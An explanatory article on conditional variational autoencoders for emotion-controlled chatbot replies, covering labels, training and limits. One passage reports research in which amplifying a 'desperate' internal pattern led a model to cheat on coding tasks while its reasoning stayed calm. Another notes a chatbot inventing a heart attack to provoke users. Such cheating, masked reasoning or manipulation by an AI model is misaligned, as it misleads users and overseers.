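# Controlling the emotional tone of chatbot replies with conditional variational autoencoders, and the limits of that control

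## What it means to set the emotion of a chatbot's reply

In emotional response generation, a task in natural language processing, a program receives a message and the name of an emotion and writes a reply that answers the message and expresses that emotion. A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) is a type of neural network that can do this. It composes the reply from the message, an emotion label and a set of random numbers, so the same message and label can lead to different replies. Researchers built chatbots of this kind mainly between 2017 and the early 2020s.

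The Emotional Chatting Machine (ECM), an early system from Tsinghua University in Beijing, is not a CVAE, but it shows the task clearly. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Emotional Chatting Machine*, begin with a user who writes: "Worst day ever. I arrived late because of the traffic." An ordinary chatbot model with no emotion label replies "You were late." ECM's reply depends on the label:

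| Emotion label | ECM's reply |
|---|---|
| Like | "I am always here to support you." |
| Happy | "Keep smiling! Things will get better." |
| Sad | "It's depressing." |
| Disgust | "Sometimes life just sucks." |
| Angry | "The traffic is too bad!" |

The angry reply expresses anger at the traffic and takes the user's side. The label "angry" did not require this, because it specifies an emotion but not whom or what the emotion is aimed at.

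In symbols, the context x is the message or conversation so far, e is the emotion label, and the reply y is a sequence of words y₁ to yₘ. The model estimates p(y | x, e), the probability of a reply given the context and the label, one word at a time:

p(y | x, e) = p(y₁ | x, e) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, e) × … × p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, x, e)

A good reply has to suit the message x and express the emotion e, but a model can do one without the other. For example, "You were late" may be relevant but has almost no emotional register, meaning the emotion expressed in a reply's wording, while "I am furious" expresses anger but does not answer the message. Zhou and colleagues specify e separately because the message does not determine it. A sad story may draw sympathy from a friend, anger from an irritable stranger and pleasure from an enemy.

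### Expressing an emotion, and three things it is not

People often confuse several abilities when they talk about "emotional" machines. In *Affective computing*, Picard (1997) distinguished recognising emotions from expressing them and from "having" them, and put the last verb in quotation marks. A chatbot can also cause emotions in the person who reads its replies. In the late commuter example, the chatbot would recognise emotion by working out that the user is upset, and express it through the wording of "The traffic is too bad!" The effect on the user is whatever the commuter feels after reading that reply. To have an emotion, the machine would need something in it that deserved to be called anger.

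ECM expresses the emotion specified by a label that arrives with the user's message, so it does not need to recognise the user's emotion when it replies. A separate program, an emotion classifier, did the recognition earlier, when it labelled the replies in the training data. However, Tsinghua University's *How can artificial intelligence manage emotional conversations?* describes ECM as a system said to identify emotions as well as engage with them.

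The emotion a reply expresses can also differ from the emotion it causes in the reader. "Keep smiling!" is cheerful, but it could easily annoy someone having a terrible day. The research vocabulary blurs this distinction. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, group content that expresses an emotion and content that evokes one under "generation". "Elicitation" is more confusing because Wu and colleagues use it for procedures that stir people's feelings, such as showing them film clips, while Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence*, use it for the process that produces an agent's own internal state.

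Setting the tone of a reply does not require knowing whether a machine has emotions. Some recent evidence shows why wording is a poor guide to what goes on inside a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns of internal activity in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts and influence what the model does. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the term implies no subjective experience.

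One test used eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a fitting reply would express, such as a cheerful mention of chest pains. The patterns at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with those just before the reply (r = 0.11), which is partly to be expected because the messages were chosen for this mismatch. It is more telling that the patterns just before the reply tracked the reply's emotion more closely (r = 0.87) than the patterns at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). So the model represents the user's emotion and the emotion of its coming reply differently. A pattern can also change the model's behavior without showing in its wording. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes an experiment in which researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate"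 pattern while the model worked on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. The model cheated more often, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

### How a network turns a message into a reply

Neural networks work on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can handle. Zhou and Wang (2017), in *MOJITALK*, trained a CVAE chatbot on Twitter conversations, with emoji as the emotion labels. They kept a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and replaced all other tokens with one placeholder. They also shortened "yessss" to "yess" rather than "yes", to keep some of the intensity that the repeated letters convey.

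Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. An emotion label can have an embedding too. ECM represents each word with 100 numbers and each emotion, such as "Angry", with another 100, so the network processes both as the same kind of object.

An encoder takes the embeddings of the message in order and condenses them into vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the whole message. A decoder then writes the reply one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, selects one, and adds it to the input for the next step, until it produces a special symbol that ends the reply. Together, the encoder and decoder form a sequence-to-sequence model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers to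 make the real replies to real messages more probable.

### One message, many good replies

Researchers took this architecture from machine translation, where the source sentence determines most of what the output should mean. In conversation, one message can have many sensible replies with different meanings, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of someone reporting a break-in, where sensible replies include "When was the break-in?", "Was anything stolen?" and "Is anyone hurt".

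A plain sequence-to-sequence model tends to give dull replies because specific answers can vary so much that each one is less probable than a generic reply. For example, if a hundred people are asked "How old are you?", ninety-five might state an age, with no single age given more than four times, while the other five say "I don't know." The most common single reply is then "I don't know", so a model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and outputs the most probable reply will give that answer.

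Real models behaved much like this. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of film subtitles and asked it what it was doing, what its name was, and how old it was. The top reply to all three questions was "I don't know." For the question about age, that reply scored −0.79, against −1.64 for "Twenty-five" (scores nearer zero mean higher probability). Only 0.45% of the training sentences contained the phrase, but it still ranked first because each specific answer was rarer.

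Li and colleagues then kept the training the same but changed how they picked the reply. They generated a long list of candidates and reranked it, favoring replies from which one could guess the original message. "I don't know" fits almost any question, so it reveals little about the message and ranks lower. On Twitter data, the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the total number of words generated rose from 0.107 to 0.270. This supports their diagnosis that rewarding probability alone causes dull replies, though it may not be the only cause. According to *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020), reasonable baseline models gave "I don't know" a higher probability than the true reply most of the time, but better training settings cut this to under 5% of cases, so some of the dullness came from poor tuning.

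Another remedy is to choose each token at random, in proportion to its probability. This makes replies more varied, but also more often ungrammatical or irrelevant, as *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019) points out. The random choices are made one word at a time, with no overall plan for the reply.

A latent variable, written z, moves the randomness to the start of the reply. The model samples z, a vector of random numbers, once before the first word, and z then influences the whole reply. "Latent" means unobserved. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017) illustrates this with a question whose answer depends on the other speaker's hobby. The message does not mention the hobby, so z has to represent it. No one assigns meanings to the numbers in z; any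 meaning they acquire comes from training. To generate varied replies, Zhao and colleagues sampled z several times and always took the most probable word at each step, so all the variety came from z.

A message leaves the emotion of the reply open. Without a label, emotion is part of the variation that the latent variable z has to cover, so it is left to chance. Adding a label makes it possible to specify the emotion. *A Conditional Variational Framework for Dialog Generation* (Shen, Su and colleagues, 2017) combined a label with a context and a latent variable, and tested the label on two tasks. In one, the label marked whether a reply should be generic. The model produced generic replies 90.9% of the time when the label was set to "generic" and avoided them 86.9% of the time when it was set to "not generic".

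The researchers' other task concerned sentiment, and there the match was over 99%. However, they had created the sentiment artificially, by attaching emoticons to the ends of messages from a technical support forum according to fixed rules. The model had to work out which emoticon came next, and it could do so without changing a word of the reply. A label can therefore score very well without affecting the emotional tone of the reply's wording.

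An emotion label does not by itself prevent dull replies, either. Of ECM's five replies to the late commuter, only the angry one mentions the traffic. The other four would suit almost any complaint. Five hand-picked examples cannot show how common this is, but there is a clear risk that a model with one stock reply will end up with one for each emotion.

### From hand-written rules to large language models

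Before 2017, systems that adapted their replies to emotion relied on hand-written rules or small datasets. ECM brought emotion labels to large-scale training, with more than four million labelled replies, and Zhou and Wang's MojiTalk followed with 64 emoji labels and a CVAE. Both reached the wider research community in 2017 and 2018, and variants of the CVAE design kept appearing into the early 2020s. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can follow instructions in ordinary language, then became the usual approach. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 146 studies of emotional support and mental health chatbots from 2020 to May 2024 and found that purpose-built networks gave way to general-purpose models after ChatGPT. *Kardia-R1* (2025) describes the same shift in research on empathetic dialogue. A developer who wants a certain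 tone today usually asks for it in the prompt, as in *ER-EDF* (2026), which requests a reply that sounds "natural, conversational, and empathetic".

CVAEs are therefore no longer the usual way to build a chatbot. Part of their original purpose was to reduce generic replies, which large models already give less often. *An Equal-Size Hard EM Algorithm for Diverse Dialogue Generation* (2022) attributes this to large models' greater capacity to represent many possible answers to one message. Lee and colleagues note that many real applications still run on rules or earlier neural networks because these are predictable and controllable, though less flexible.

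The CVAE is still worth studying because its parts are explicit. The label and z enter at known points, so a researcher can change one, hold the other fixed and check whether the words change. If the reply stays the same when z changes, the decoder is not using z. If it stays the same when the label changes, the control has failed, and the researcher knows where to start looking. A large language model has no such labelled input. The request for warmth is a few words among perhaps thousands, and the network's representation of emotion is spread through its internal activity. To find that representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write more than 200,000 stories, twelve for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotion words.

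## The emotion label: where it comes from and who chooses it

A model needs many replies with emotion labels to learn how angry replies differ from happy ones. Labelling hundreds of thousands of replies by hand would be slow and expensive, so MojiTalk used the emojis that Twitter users had put in their own replies as labels, and ECM used labels from an emotion classifier. A chatbot in use has no finished reply to take a label from, so a person or another program has to choose the label.

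### Emojis as labels

Zhou and Wang collected pairs of tweets, each a message and its reply, from 12 to 14 August 2017. They kept a pair only if the reply contained at least one of 64 common emojis. They left out tweets that were not in English, tweets with links, images or videos, and tweets with fewer than three words. This left 596,959 pairs for training and 65,200 for tuning and testing.

Many replies contain several emojis, but MojiTalk needs exactly one label per reply. Zhou and Wang chose the emoji that occurs most often in the reply, so a reply with two hearts and one crying face is labeled with the heart. In a tie, they chose the emoji that is rarer in the whole corpus, hypothesizing that it better represents what the writer wanted to express. The rule is easy to apply to half a million replies, but it discards mixed feelings, since a reply with one heart and one crying face is labeled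 with only one of them.

An emoji at least comes from the person who wrote the reply, whereas most emotion datasets rely on other people's guesses, which often miss what the writer felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared writers' own emotion labels with labels from outsiders. Neither human annotators nor large language models matched the writers' labels well, although the models nearly always did better than the humans. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) made the same comparison for customer service chats and found agreement of about 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

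This gap matters less for a chatbot than it might seem, because the label only has to describe the emotion a reader finds in the wording, and an outside annotator can judge that. The writer's emoji can be a worse guide than the annotator's label if it stands for a feeling the words don't show.

### What an emoji reveals about emotion

Zhou and Wang assume that the emoji conveys the underlying emotion of the reply. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), which tested how well readers identify the emotion in short social media posts, offers some support for this when people mean what they write. In literal posts, emoji-like cues multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.76. For sarcastic posts with such cues, the odds of a correct answer were about half those for literal posts without any, and readers were unsure more often than for any other kind of post.

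The sentiment of a tweet's words also often differs from that of its emoji. In *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score*, James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues (2026) removed the emojis from 15,398 tweets and used software to score the remaining text as positive or negative. They then compared the result with the main emoji's score in a published list of emoji sentiment. The two matched in 58.94% of tweets. The tweets came from a collection made for sarcasm research, and 34% of them were sarcastic, so agreement might be higher in ordinary tweets. But sarcasm explains little of the mismatch, because agreement was only 60.81% among the tweets that were not sarcastic, against 55.34% among those that were.

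Some of this is probably error in the text scoring, and some may arise because the emoji supplies a feeling that the words lack. If someone replies "thanks" with an eye-roll, only the emoji conveys annoyance. A model trained on this pair learns that "thanks" suits the eye-roll label, but without the emoji the reply is polite.

The same emoji can also mean different things to different people. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 523 people in the UK and China to match emoji faces to six emotions, and found that age, gender and culture all affected the answers (*Individual differences in emoji comprehension*). *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference* (2024) reports that one emoji on the Chinese messaging app WeChat means "goodbye" or "see you later" to many middle-aged and older users, while younger users often read it as speechlessness or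 even the end of a friendship. In *People's Views on Smiley Emoji on WeChat Platform, Positive Emotion and Sarcasm* (2026), a survey of only 29 people, the plain smile was one of the two emojis with by far the highest sarcasm ratings.

So an emoji label is best understood as an instruction to write the way people write when they use that emoji, irony included. Zhou and Wang make a similar argument, that an agent which imitates this style has captured the emotion "to some extent". Their corpus contains too little fear and disgust, because people on Twitter seldom express them with emojis from the list. A few emojis are also far more common than the rest.

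### Labels from a classifier

A classifier can label text that has no emoji, which is most text. Zhou and colleagues started with 23,105 sentences from the Chinese social network Weibo, which people had labelled by hand for the NLPCC research competition. They dropped two rare categories, fear and surprise, and trained several classifiers on the remaining six. A method that looked up words in an emotion dictionary was right for 43.2% of the test sentences. The best neural network reached 62.3%, and Zhou and colleagues used it to label the Weibo replies on which they trained ECM.

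Ruan and Ling (2021), in *Emotion-Regularized Conditional Variational Autoencoder for Emotional Response Generation*, used the same method for Emo-CVAE, a later chatbot model. They built their classifier with 61,483 hand-labelled sentences and BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and kept all eight categories. The classifier was right 68% of the time, and they used it to label the replies in 1.7 million training pairs, also from Weibo.

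| Label | ECM: replies | ECM: share | Emo-CVAE: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 1,365,371 | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Like | 1,226,954 | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| Disgust | 689,295 | 15.8% | 9.9% |
| Sad | 537,028 | 12.3% | 6.9% |
| Happy | 306,364 | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Angry | 234,635 | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Surprise | not used | not used | 5.1% |
| Fear | not used | not used | 1.2% |

ECM's data had almost six replies labelled "other" for every one labelled angry. These shares come from the classifiers' labels, so nobody knows how many replies are really angry. Both classifiers also learned from single sentences but labelled replies taken out of their conversations, so their accuracy on those replies could well be lower than on the test sentences.

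Rare emotions suffer most from classifier errors. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 replies are angry (5%). A classifier catches 60% of them, which gives 30 correct "angry" labels. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 950 replies, which gives 47.5 false ones. The share of "angry" labels that are right is then

30 / (30 + 47.5) ≈ 39%

These error rates are invented, but the effect is general. The classifier is right about 93% of the time about whether a reply is angry, yet most of its "angry" labels are wrong. With the same error rates, 84% of the labels for an emotion that makes up 30% of replies would be right.

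A model can still learn from such labels. In the example, anger is nearly eight times as common among the "angry" replies as in the whole set, so the label shifts the wording in the right direction. But the model also learns from the false labels, and may produce replies that aren't angry when someone asks for anger. Zhou and colleagues admit that their labels are noisy, call them good enough in practice, and leave the effect of the errors to future work. The errors are hard to notice because both teams reused their labeling classifiers to judge their finished chatbots.

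Human raters found ECM's angry and disgusted replies less suitable than those of simpler models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training examples, which is plausible for anger but doesn't explain disgust. Disgust had more than twice as many training replies as happiness, and happiness did well. Noisy labels could be part of the reason for the weak results for disgust, or disgust may be harder to express in a fitting reply.

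A newer approach keeps the uncertainty in the label. Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, had several large language models choose emojis for each turn of a conversation and state how confident they were. They stored the votes as proportions, so a reply might be 60% one emoji and 40% another. People who checked these labels accepted 99.69% as valid. But when people chose emojis themselves for 120 turns, their choices overlapped with the models' by only 0.449 on a scale from 0 to 1. Apparently, many emojis are plausible for the same sentence, which is a good reason not to assign it only one. Grouping emojis with similar uses raised the overlap to 0.670.

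### Categories or scales

When emotion labels are separate categories, mistaking "happy" for "like" and mistaking it for "angry" count as equally wrong, and a developer cannot ask for mild annoyance rather than rage. Psychologists often describe emotions with two scales instead, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Russell's circumplex model arranges emotions in a circle with these two scales as its axes.

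*AI with Emotions* (2025) applied this to large language models by prompting them to play a character whose emotional state was given as two numbers between −1 and 1 rather than as a word. The experiment used 12 evenly spaced states, but a developer could choose any values in between and change them gradually during a conversation. The scales also seem to match patterns inside such models. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions for valence and arousal in the internal activity of three models. Pushing the activity along these directions steadily changed the tone of the text.

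Describing an emotion with two numbers also loses information. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and excited, so they lie close together on the circle, although an angry reply reads very differently from a frightened one. Categories are good for choosing the emotion, and scales are good for setting its strength.

### Choosing the label for a new reply

The simplest option is to let a user or developer set the label. ECM and MojiTalk both take the label as given. In one test, Zhou and Wang generated replies to each tweet for all 64 emojis, so nobody had to decide which emoji would suit the tweet. A good score on such a test is no evidence that a chatbot could choose a fitting emotion by itself. A developer might set the label to "happy" once and leave it there. The tone is then predictable, but the chatbot will sound just as cheerful when a user writes about a death in the family.

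Zhou and colleagues suggested two ways to automate the choice, without testing either. One was to give the chatbot a personality and some background knowledge. The other was to copy what people usually do: find the emotion of the message, look up which emotion most often follows it in the training data, and use that as the label. They had already counted these pairs, which they call emotion interaction patterns. For each pair, they calculated how often a reply has emotion eᵣ when the message has emotion eₚ:

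P(eᵣ | eₚ) = P(eᵣ, eₚ) / P(eₚ)

Replies to happy messages were mostly labelled "like" or "happy". Replies often had the same emotion as the message, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as empathy. That interpretation is generous for anger, since people who answer anger with anger may just be quarrelling. The most common reply emotion is also not always the best one. And because "other" is a large category, the lookup would often select it, and the reply would have no particular emotion.

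The counts are unreliable because the classifier has to label both the message and the reply. If it is right 62.3% of the time and its errors on the two are independent, it labels both correctly in only about 39% of pairs.

The patterns help explain where ECM fails. One test message was "Knowing the truth, I laughed myself to tears". With the label "happy", ECM replied "I can't help laugh myself to tears." With "angry", it replied "What do you mean? I don't understand." and with "disgust", "Is this true?" Neither of the last two replies clearly expresses the requested emotion. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples, classifier errors or both.

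The two causes make each other worse. If only 10 of 1,000 replies to happy messages are angry, a classifier with the same invented error rates as before finds 6 of them and wrongly flags about 50 others. Only about 11% of the replies labelled "angry" are really angry. Most of the "angry" examples used to train the model are therefore ordinary replies with the wrong label, so a puzzled question is a reasonable output.

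Another option is to train a model to predict a fitting emotion from the whole conversation. Gao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *CAB*, did this with EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of conversations in which a speaker describes an emotional experience and a listener responds. The chatbot plays the listener. CAB predicts an emotion for each of the two people, out of 32 categories, and has a separate latent variable for each. It then blends them:

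z = β × z_speaker + (1 − β) × z_listener

The number β measures how similar the two predicted emotions are. The blend comes mainly from the speaker's variable when they are very similar, and more from the listener's when they are less so (70% if β is 0.3). The reply can therefore differ in emotion from the message. For example, it can be hopeful when the speaker is anxious about a job interview.

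CAB predicted the speaker's emotion correctly in 40.52% of cases and the listener's in 72.23%. But EmpatheticDialogues has no emotion labels for the listener's turns, so Gao and colleagues used a classifier to add them, and that classifier was right only about 63% of the time on test data. The 72.23% therefore measures how often CAB agreed with the classifier, including when the classifier was wrong.

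Modelling both people's emotions seems to help, since accuracy in predicting the speaker's emotion fell to 34.25% when Gao and colleagues removed the listener's. The benefit for the replies is less clear. Three raters, who agreed only weakly, gave CAB 3.52 out of 5 for empathy, against 3.44 for the best earlier system. In direct comparisons with that system, CAB won 33% of the time and lost 31%. CAB also added other features, including a source of general knowledge, so even this small lead may not come from modelling both people's emotions.

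EmoStance combines a prediction from the conversation with a table of which emotional tones usually follow which, much like ECM's interaction patterns, and uses the result to steer a large language model. Excluding ties and cases where both replies were bad, EmoStance was preferred by human judges in 62.2% of comparisons with seven other systems. But it won only 54.4% against the same language model with no emotional control and 56.5% against that model with a prompt, and both results could be due to chance. Its clearest gains were in how specific the replies were to the conversation and how responsive they seemed to the speaker. Its lead in emotional appropriateness was too small to be sure of. Jin and colleagues point out that a conversation often allows several good emotional responses, so a prediction that differs from the real reply is not necessarily wrong.

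### Labels for the emotion a reply should cause

In all these systems, the label describes the reply, but it can instead describe how the user should feel after reading it. Li, Feng and colleagues (2020) explain the difference in *EmoElicitor* with the example of a user whose cat has just died. An ordinary emotional chatbot given the label "happiness" might answer, "I love cats, and they are so cute!", which sounds happy but won't make the user happy. If the goal is for the user to feel happy, a better answer is "Sorry to hear that. I'm always here for you."

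EmoElicitor learned this kind of label from Twitter conversations with at least three turns: a message, a reply and the first person's next message. The label is the emoji in that next message. Li, Feng and colleagues used 58 of MojiTalk's 64 emojis and similar rules for choosing one when a message had several. They trained the model on 137,421 conversations, after removing the emojis from the replies.

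During training, one part of the model also reads the first person's next message, to learn how replies relate to reactions. When the model is generating a reply, that message does not exist yet, so it has only the context and the label. EmoElicitor also samples a new latent variable for every word, rather than one for the whole reply as an ordinary CVAE does, to give the label more influence throughout the sentence.

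Five graduate students judged whether replies to 200 messages could cause the requested emotion. EmoElicitor succeeded in 55.7% of cases, a CVAE with a single latent variable in 43.2%, and a model without a latent variable in 38.2%. One emoji made up 34% of the labels, and the sample they judged had the same distribution, so a model could score fairly well by always targeting the most common reaction. In a published example, the model without a latent variable gave the same reply for three different emojis.

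An automatic test found much smaller differences. A classifier predicted which emoji would follow from the context and the reply. The requested emoji was among its top ten predictions 23.0% of the time for EmoElicitor, against 22.0% and 21.5% for the other two models. The labels also have a weakness, because the reply may not have caused the emotion that the emoji in the user's next message expresses. Someone who has just announced a wedding will probably send a happy emoji whatever the reply is.

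A chatbot can also cause an emotion in ways that nobody would want. When a user asked whether "they" were all okay, one of EmoElicitor's replies was "I'm good. They're just having a heart attack". This reply would get a reaction, but the heart attack is invented. Labels of this kind bring a chatbot closer to manipulating its users.

Gong, Min and Zhang (2023), in *Eliciting Rich Positive Emotions in Dialogue Generation*, trained their model, EE-CVAE, on 22,732 lines from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*. An existing dataset gives the emotion of every character in each clip. When one character speaks, the others' emotions count as reactions to the line. Two annotators checked a sample to see whether the text alone could cause the emotion, and agreed 80% of the time (a kappa of 0.491, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance).

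Since so few lines had labels, Gong and colleagues first trained the model on more than 200,000 unlabelled lines from *Friends* and film and television subtitles. They treated the emotion a reply should cause as a second latent variable, which the model can infer when there is no label. During training, they also used two checks to test whether the emotion and the rest of the content can be recovered from the generated reply.

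EE-CVAE's replies are meant to cause only joy, trust and anticipation. Human judges thought they would cause the intended emotion in 44.8% of cases, against 29.0% for an earlier model, EmpDG. This comparison gives EE-CVAE an advantage, because EmpDG can handle only one emotion at a time and Gong and colleagues had to train a separate copy on each small part of the data. A comparison of three versions of EE-CVAE is more informative. All three had to cause positive emotions, and in 51% of cases judges chose the version trained on both positive and negative emotions as the best. Its extra training data may explain part of that result.

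The label alone does not seem to be enough for this task. *Emotion Eliciting Machine* (2021) found that adding only information about the user's emotion to a model had a very limited effect on how positive the user's reaction would be. In the human tests of EmoElicitor and EE-CVAE, judges read finished replies and estimated how someone else would feel, so the tests did not measure users' own reactions. The reactions used to train EE-CVAE were also scripted, because they came from sitcom characters.

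## How a conditional variational autoencoder produces a reply

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short vector and rebuilds the input from that vector. In 2013, Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each input into a probability distribution instead of a single vector. Decoding vectors drawn from such a distribution produces new examples. Sohn, Lee and Yan added a condition in 2015 so that a user could specify part of the result. Zhao and colleagues adapted this conditional version to conversation in 2017, using the dialogue so far as the condition. In MojiTalk, Zhou and Wang made an emoji part of the condition.

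### The parts of the model

Zhou and Wang started with a sequence-to-sequence model that took an emoji as well as a message. They turned it into a CVAE by adding a second encoder, a recognition network, and a prior network.

| Part | Input | Output | Runs during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context encoder | The message, with 128 numbers per word | Message vector | Training and generation |
| Emoji layer | The embedding of the emoji label | 12 numbers | Training and generation |
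| Reply encoder | The real reply | Reply vector | Training |
| Recognition network | Message vector, emoji numbers, reply vector | 268 means and 268 variances | Training |
| Prior network | Message vector, emoji numbers | 268 means and 268 variances | Training and generation |
| Decoder | Message vector, emoji numbers, z, the words so far | A probability for every word in the vocabulary | Training and generation |

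The message vector and the 12 emoji numbers make up the condition, which the recognition network, the prior network and the decoder all receive. The context encoder does not receive the emoji, so it encodes a message the same way whichever emoji is chosen.

### One training step

A training pair might match the late commuter's message with the reply "ugh, traffic is the worst", labelled with an angry face. One encoder processes the message and another processes the reply, each working through its text both forwards and backwards. The two encoders have the same design but separate parameters.

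The recognition network then estimates which values of z would suit this reply. Because it has the reply as input, it can encode in z details that the message and the emoji don't specify, for example that the reply complains about traffic in general and offers no sympathy. The prior network estimates z from the message and the emoji alone, so its estimate has to cover all the angry replies that people might send. Each estimate consists of 268 normal distributions, one for each number in z, each with a mean μ and a variance σ².

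Next, the model draws z from the recognition network's distributions. A random draw is a problem for training, because the training algorithm works by calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the result, and it cannot do this through a random draw. Kingma and Welling's solution, the reparameterisation trick, is to draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and calculate

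z = μ + σ × ε

If the mean μ is 1, the variance is 0.25 (so σ is 0.5) and ε is −0.6, then z = 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.7. All the randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the network. The algorithm can therefore treat ε as a fixed number and work out how changing μ or σ would affect z and, through it, the reply.

The decoder takes the condition and z and predicts the reply one word at a time. During training, it receives the real earlier words, even if it would have predicted different ones. For example, after "ugh, traffic is the", it should give "worst" a high probability. An attention mechanism also lets it use the individual words of the message at each step. The training algorithm then adjusts all the networks together, based on how probable the decoder made the real reply and how far apart the two estimates of z were.

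### Generating a reply

During a conversation, the chatbot has no real reply to encode, so it does not use the reply encoder or the recognition network. The model encodes the message, adds the 12 numbers for the requested emoji, and draws z from the prior network's distributions. The decoder then writes the reply, using its own earlier words as input.

MojiTalk generates five replies to each message, with a new z each time. An emotion classifier then scores how well each reply fits the requested emoji, and the system keeps the best one. This reranking step is separate from the CVAE, but it affects the results. Zhou and Wang did not describe a similar step for their sequence-to-sequence model, so some of the CVAE's advantage in emotion accuracy may come from choosing among five replies.

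One test message came from someone who had cancelled a live stream because they were ill and had lost their voice. With the folded-hands emoji as the label, the sequence-to-sequence model replied "i'm sorry for your loss", and the CVAE replied "hi jason, i'll be praying for you". The CVAE's reply suits both the message and the emoji better, but nothing in the message indicates that the writer is called Jason. With another emoji, the CVAE replied "hope you are okay hun!"

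### What training maximises

Ideally, training would make the real reply y as probable as possible given the message x and the label e. In a model with a latent variable, this probability is an average over every possible z, weighted by how probable the prior network considers it:

p(y | x, e) = ∫ p(y | x, e, z) p(z | x, e) dz

No one can calculate this integral exactly over 268 dimensions. Estimating it by drawing z from the prior network would also be very inefficient, because most draws would suit some other reply. CVAE training therefore maximises a quantity that it can estimate from a single well-chosen z:

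L = E[log p(y | x, e, z)] − KL(q(z | x, e, y) ‖ p(z | x, e))

Here q is the recognition network's distribution, and E is the average over values of z drawn from it. The first term, the reconstruction term, rewards the decoder for giving the real reply a high probability and the recognition network for choosing values of z that help the decoder do so. The second term subtracts the KL divergence between the recognition network's distribution and the prior network's, which penalises the recognition network for choosing values to which the prior network gives low probability.

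Without this penalty, the recognition network could encode the entire reply in z. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) describes this extreme case, in which the decoder would only have to copy the reply from z. The decoder would score perfectly in training but be useless afterwards, when there is no reply to encode.

L is a lower bound on log p(y | x, e), which means that it can equal this value but never exceed it. The reason follows from Bayes' rule, which gives, for any z,

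p(y | x, e) = p(y | x, e, z) × p(z | x, e) / p(z | x, e, y)

Taking logarithms, averaging over q and rearranging gives

log p(y | x, e) = L + KL(q(z | x, e, y) ‖ p(z | x, e, y))

The last term is the KL divergence between the recognition network's distribution and the true posterior, which is the distribution of z that the rest of the model implies once the reply is known. A KL divergence is never negative, so L cannot be greater than log p(y | x, e). The two are equal when the recognition network's distribution matches the true posterior exactly.

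### The size of the KL penalty

For two normal distributions over a single number, the KL divergence is

KL = ln(σₚ / σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μₚ)²) / (2σₚ²) − ½

where q stands for the recognition network and p for the prior network. Suppose that the recognition network gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, while the prior network gives a standard normal distribution. Then

KL = ln(1 / 0.5) + (0.25 + 1) / 2 − 0.5 = 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 ≈ 0.82 nats

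The penalty is positive because the recognition network's distribution is shifted relative to the prior and narrower than it. The penalty would be zero if the two distributions were identical. The model treats the 268 numbers in z as independent, so the total penalty is the sum of their individual penalties.

MojiTalk's CVAE finished training with a total of 27.0 nats, an average of about 0.10 per number. The total would be the same if 33 of the numbers were like the one in the example and the other 235 matched the prior network exactly. Zhou and Wang take the balance between this figure and a reconstruction loss of 42.2 as confirmation that the model learned a meaningful latent variable. That balance does indicate that z depends on the reply, but the dependence could be on something as trivial as the reply's length.

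The KL penalty can be understood as a penalty on the information that z carries about a particular reply. Even the best possible prior network can only match the average of the recognition network's distributions over all the replies to a given message and label. The KL divergence that remains is, on average, equal to that information. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) points out that a prior that depends on the context, as MojiTalk's does, can move towards the recognition network's distributions, which lowers the penalty without removing information from z.

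During training, the decoder learns to write from values of z that contain hints about the real reply, but during generation it gets values chosen without any reply. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) calls this problem answer leakage and splits the recognition network's mean into a part based on the input and a shift that depends on the answer. Only the first part is available during generation.

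The mismatch may be one reason MojiTalk's CVAE sometimes gives off-topic replies. Zhou and Wang acknowledge that some are too varied to be likely answers to the tweet. When someone complained that the football programme *Match of the Day* was delayed, one reply was "you can't do it bc you're in my mentions".

### When the decoder ignores z

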